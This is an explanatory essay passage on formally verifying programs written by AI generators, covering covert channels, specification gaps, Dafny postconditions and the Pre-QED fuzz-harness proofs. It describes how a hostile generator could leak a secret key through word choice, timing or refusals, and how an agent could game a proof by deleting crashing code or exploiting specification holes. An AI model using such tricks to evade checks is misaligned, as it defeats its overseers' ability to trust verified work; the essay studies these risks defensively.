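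No tie-breaking rule will work for a task like writing a report on last year's sales, because a specification that permitted only one text would have to determine every word. A huge number of texts would be acceptable, and by choosing between two equally good words in 256 places, the writer could encode the whole 256-bit key.

For open-ended tasks, a more practical defence is to require that the secret key have no effect on the answer, a form of noninterference, or to keep the key out of the program's reach. Either approach protects the key without restricting how the answer is worded. But the program's author may want to use that freedom for something else, such as making one sales region look better than another.

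Even if a specification fixes the answer exactly, the program can still vary when the answer arrives. If the spy can tell a quick answer from a slow one, each request can leak one bit, and the whole key takes 256 requests. Allowing the program to decline requests has the same effect, because the spy can tell a refusal from an answer. Timing can also leak a key by accident. The National Academies note that an attacker may be able to work out the key of a provably correct implementation of the RSA encryption algorithm from how long it takes to run. A hostile author could create such a delay on purpose. A separate component can prevent most of this by holding every answer until a fixed time has passed, though the program could still signal by missing the deadline.

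### Specifications that the generator did not write

All these calculations assume that somebody has written down the right requirement. The independence condition of De Millo and his colleagues suggests that someone other than the generator should write it. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) shows what can happen when a system checks only whether a program verifies.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of 164 short exercises, using an existing design for producing verified Python programs through Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to anything defined in a separate specification. The model was not cheating, since the example in its prompt had no postcondition either. The example had only expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof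 and the program checks when it runs. Dafny had proved that the programs were well formed and would finish, but a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" would probably expect more.

Vempaty and colleagues' system has one agent write the specification, another write the program and a third work on the proof. It rejects any program whose postconditions do not mention a definition from the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs for one set of Rust problems failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% for another. Vempaty and colleagues take these failures as a sign that specifications missed the requirement, although some may have other causes. All the agents used the same model, so they could easily share a misunderstanding. The rule about definitions is also easy to evade on purpose, because a specification can define "Correct" as a condition that is always true and the postcondition can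 then mention "Correct".

A better test is whether the specification rejects wrong answers. Mutation testing can supply these by making small changes to a correct program. For 100 pupils and 40 seats per bus, the two-clause bus specification accepts 3 buses and correctly rejects 2 and 4.

Yang and colleagues used only ten wrong outputs for each exercise. If a specification rejects ten randomly chosen wrong outputs, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that it accepts fewer than about 26% of wrong outputs of that kind. With 55 outputs, the bound falls to about 5%. Neither bound applies to an output that somebody chose because the specification accepts it.

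A test that supplies 100, 40 and a proposed answer also misses the two-line bus program, which sets both the pupils and the buses to zero, because the test doesn't allow for a program that changes the number of pupils. To find this flaw, the tester would have to submit whole programs for verification. Small changes to a program written in good faith are unlikely to produce the two-line one, though a person trying to defeat the specification might think of it in a few minutes.

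Specifications also need reviewers whose job is to break them. *Verus-SpecGym* gives some evidence that this helps, because the competitors' "hacks" exposed faults in specifications that the competition's official tests missed.

Schell would have called this another game of wits, but it is fairer to the defenders than the one he described, because a specification may be only a page long and the reviewers can work before the generator sees anything. Whoever writes the specification should not see the wrong programs in advance, or they may write a specification that rejects those programs and little else.

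These precautions work well against an optimiser, which tends to exploit the hole that is easiest to find. They also stop a generator from introducing one itself. However, a patient saboteur who receives the finished specification can still look for a hole that all the reviewers missed.

### What a proof covers

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but remarks that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. CompCert, the verified C compiler, shows why it helps to know which parts the proof covers. In 2011, researchers reported on a tool that generated random C programs and compared how different compilers translated them. According to the National Academies, the tool found hundreds of bugs in mainstream compilers and only a handful in CompCert. All of the CompCert bugs were in its front end, which was unverified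 at the time.

An announcement can easily leave it unclear which parts of a system are verified. In October 2025, the company Succinct Labs announced a joint project to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification had established strong properties of certain parts of the system.

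*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger example, in which Anthropic and its partner Theorem produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes random data to the library to see whether it crashes. The project compiled the library and the harness together, with added checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. A tool then generated the theorem that the compiled program never crashes, and a Claude agent tried to prove it in the proof assistant Rocq. Rocq's proof kernel checked the proofs, which typically ran to about 600,000 lines each.

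This arrangement restored much of the independence. The harnesses came from the libraries' own projects, which had maintained them for testing, and the agent could not edit the theorem. But the agent could patch the library when it found a real bug, and the tool then generated a new theorem about the patched version. An agent could have exploited this by removing any code that might crash. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged all patches for people to audit. The penalty discourages an optimiser from making unnecessary changes, but protection against a saboteur would depend entirely on the audit.

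The agents found hundreds of bugs, including some that took inputs of tens of megabytes to trigger and that random testing would probably have missed. The proofs were therefore valuable even where they first led to a repair. Lim and colleagues object to what the theorems leave out.

They illustrate it with a small invented library that reads data from a stream. A client opens the stream, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The reading function should limit each request to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the stream's total length as the limit. Suppose a stream holds 64 bytes and a client asks for 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at position 40, and the function permits it because the request for 40 bytes is smaller than the total of 64. It copies bytes 40 to 79, and the last 16 lie outside the stream.

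The library's harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read, the total length and the remaining length are the same, so the harness never crashes, and a proof of this is valid. An ordinary client that reads twice will still trigger the bug. An attacker who knows about the proof could also use the harness to find where the proof offers no protection.

Lim and colleagues measured how much real harnesses leave out in 29 of the libraries whose proofs were public. On average, 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs appeared in its harnesses. The figure was 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format, and 58% for the compression library zlib. These percentages probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because one function may call many others inside the library. They may also overstate the protection, since a harness can call every function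 but in only one order.

Lim and colleagues propose "verification harnesses", which treat their input as a list of instructions to open, read or close, and skip any instruction that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A theorem about all inputs then covers every permitted sequence of calls, including two reads in a row. They used AI agents to build harnesses for the 29 libraries, and people then reviewed them. On average, the harnesses mentioned 89.3% of a library's functions. They also found new bugs when they used the harnesses for ordinary testing.

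They have not yet proved theorems about these harnesses. The proofs will be harder than those about a fixed sequence, which can follow the program from start to finish, because covering sequences of any length requires an invariant. In the example, the invariant is that the current position never exceeds the stream's length, and the faulty function does not preserve it.

The new harness is itself a specification and can also have gaps. Lim and colleagues note that a client may have several streams open at once, but their example harness keeps at most one open, so it would not catch a bug that appears only when two are open. The theorem would also cover only clients that follow the library's rules. It would protect such a client when it passes an attacker's data to the library, but not a system that lets the attacker call the library's functions directly.

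A useful label for a verified library would therefore list the exact version, the functions and call sequences that the theorem covers, the largest input it covers, and the machine model it assumes. It would also include who wrote the specification and whether the prover changed the code. Much of this information is public for the October proofs. Users can use the label to see where they still need tests, confinement or another proof, although it cannot stop an attack.
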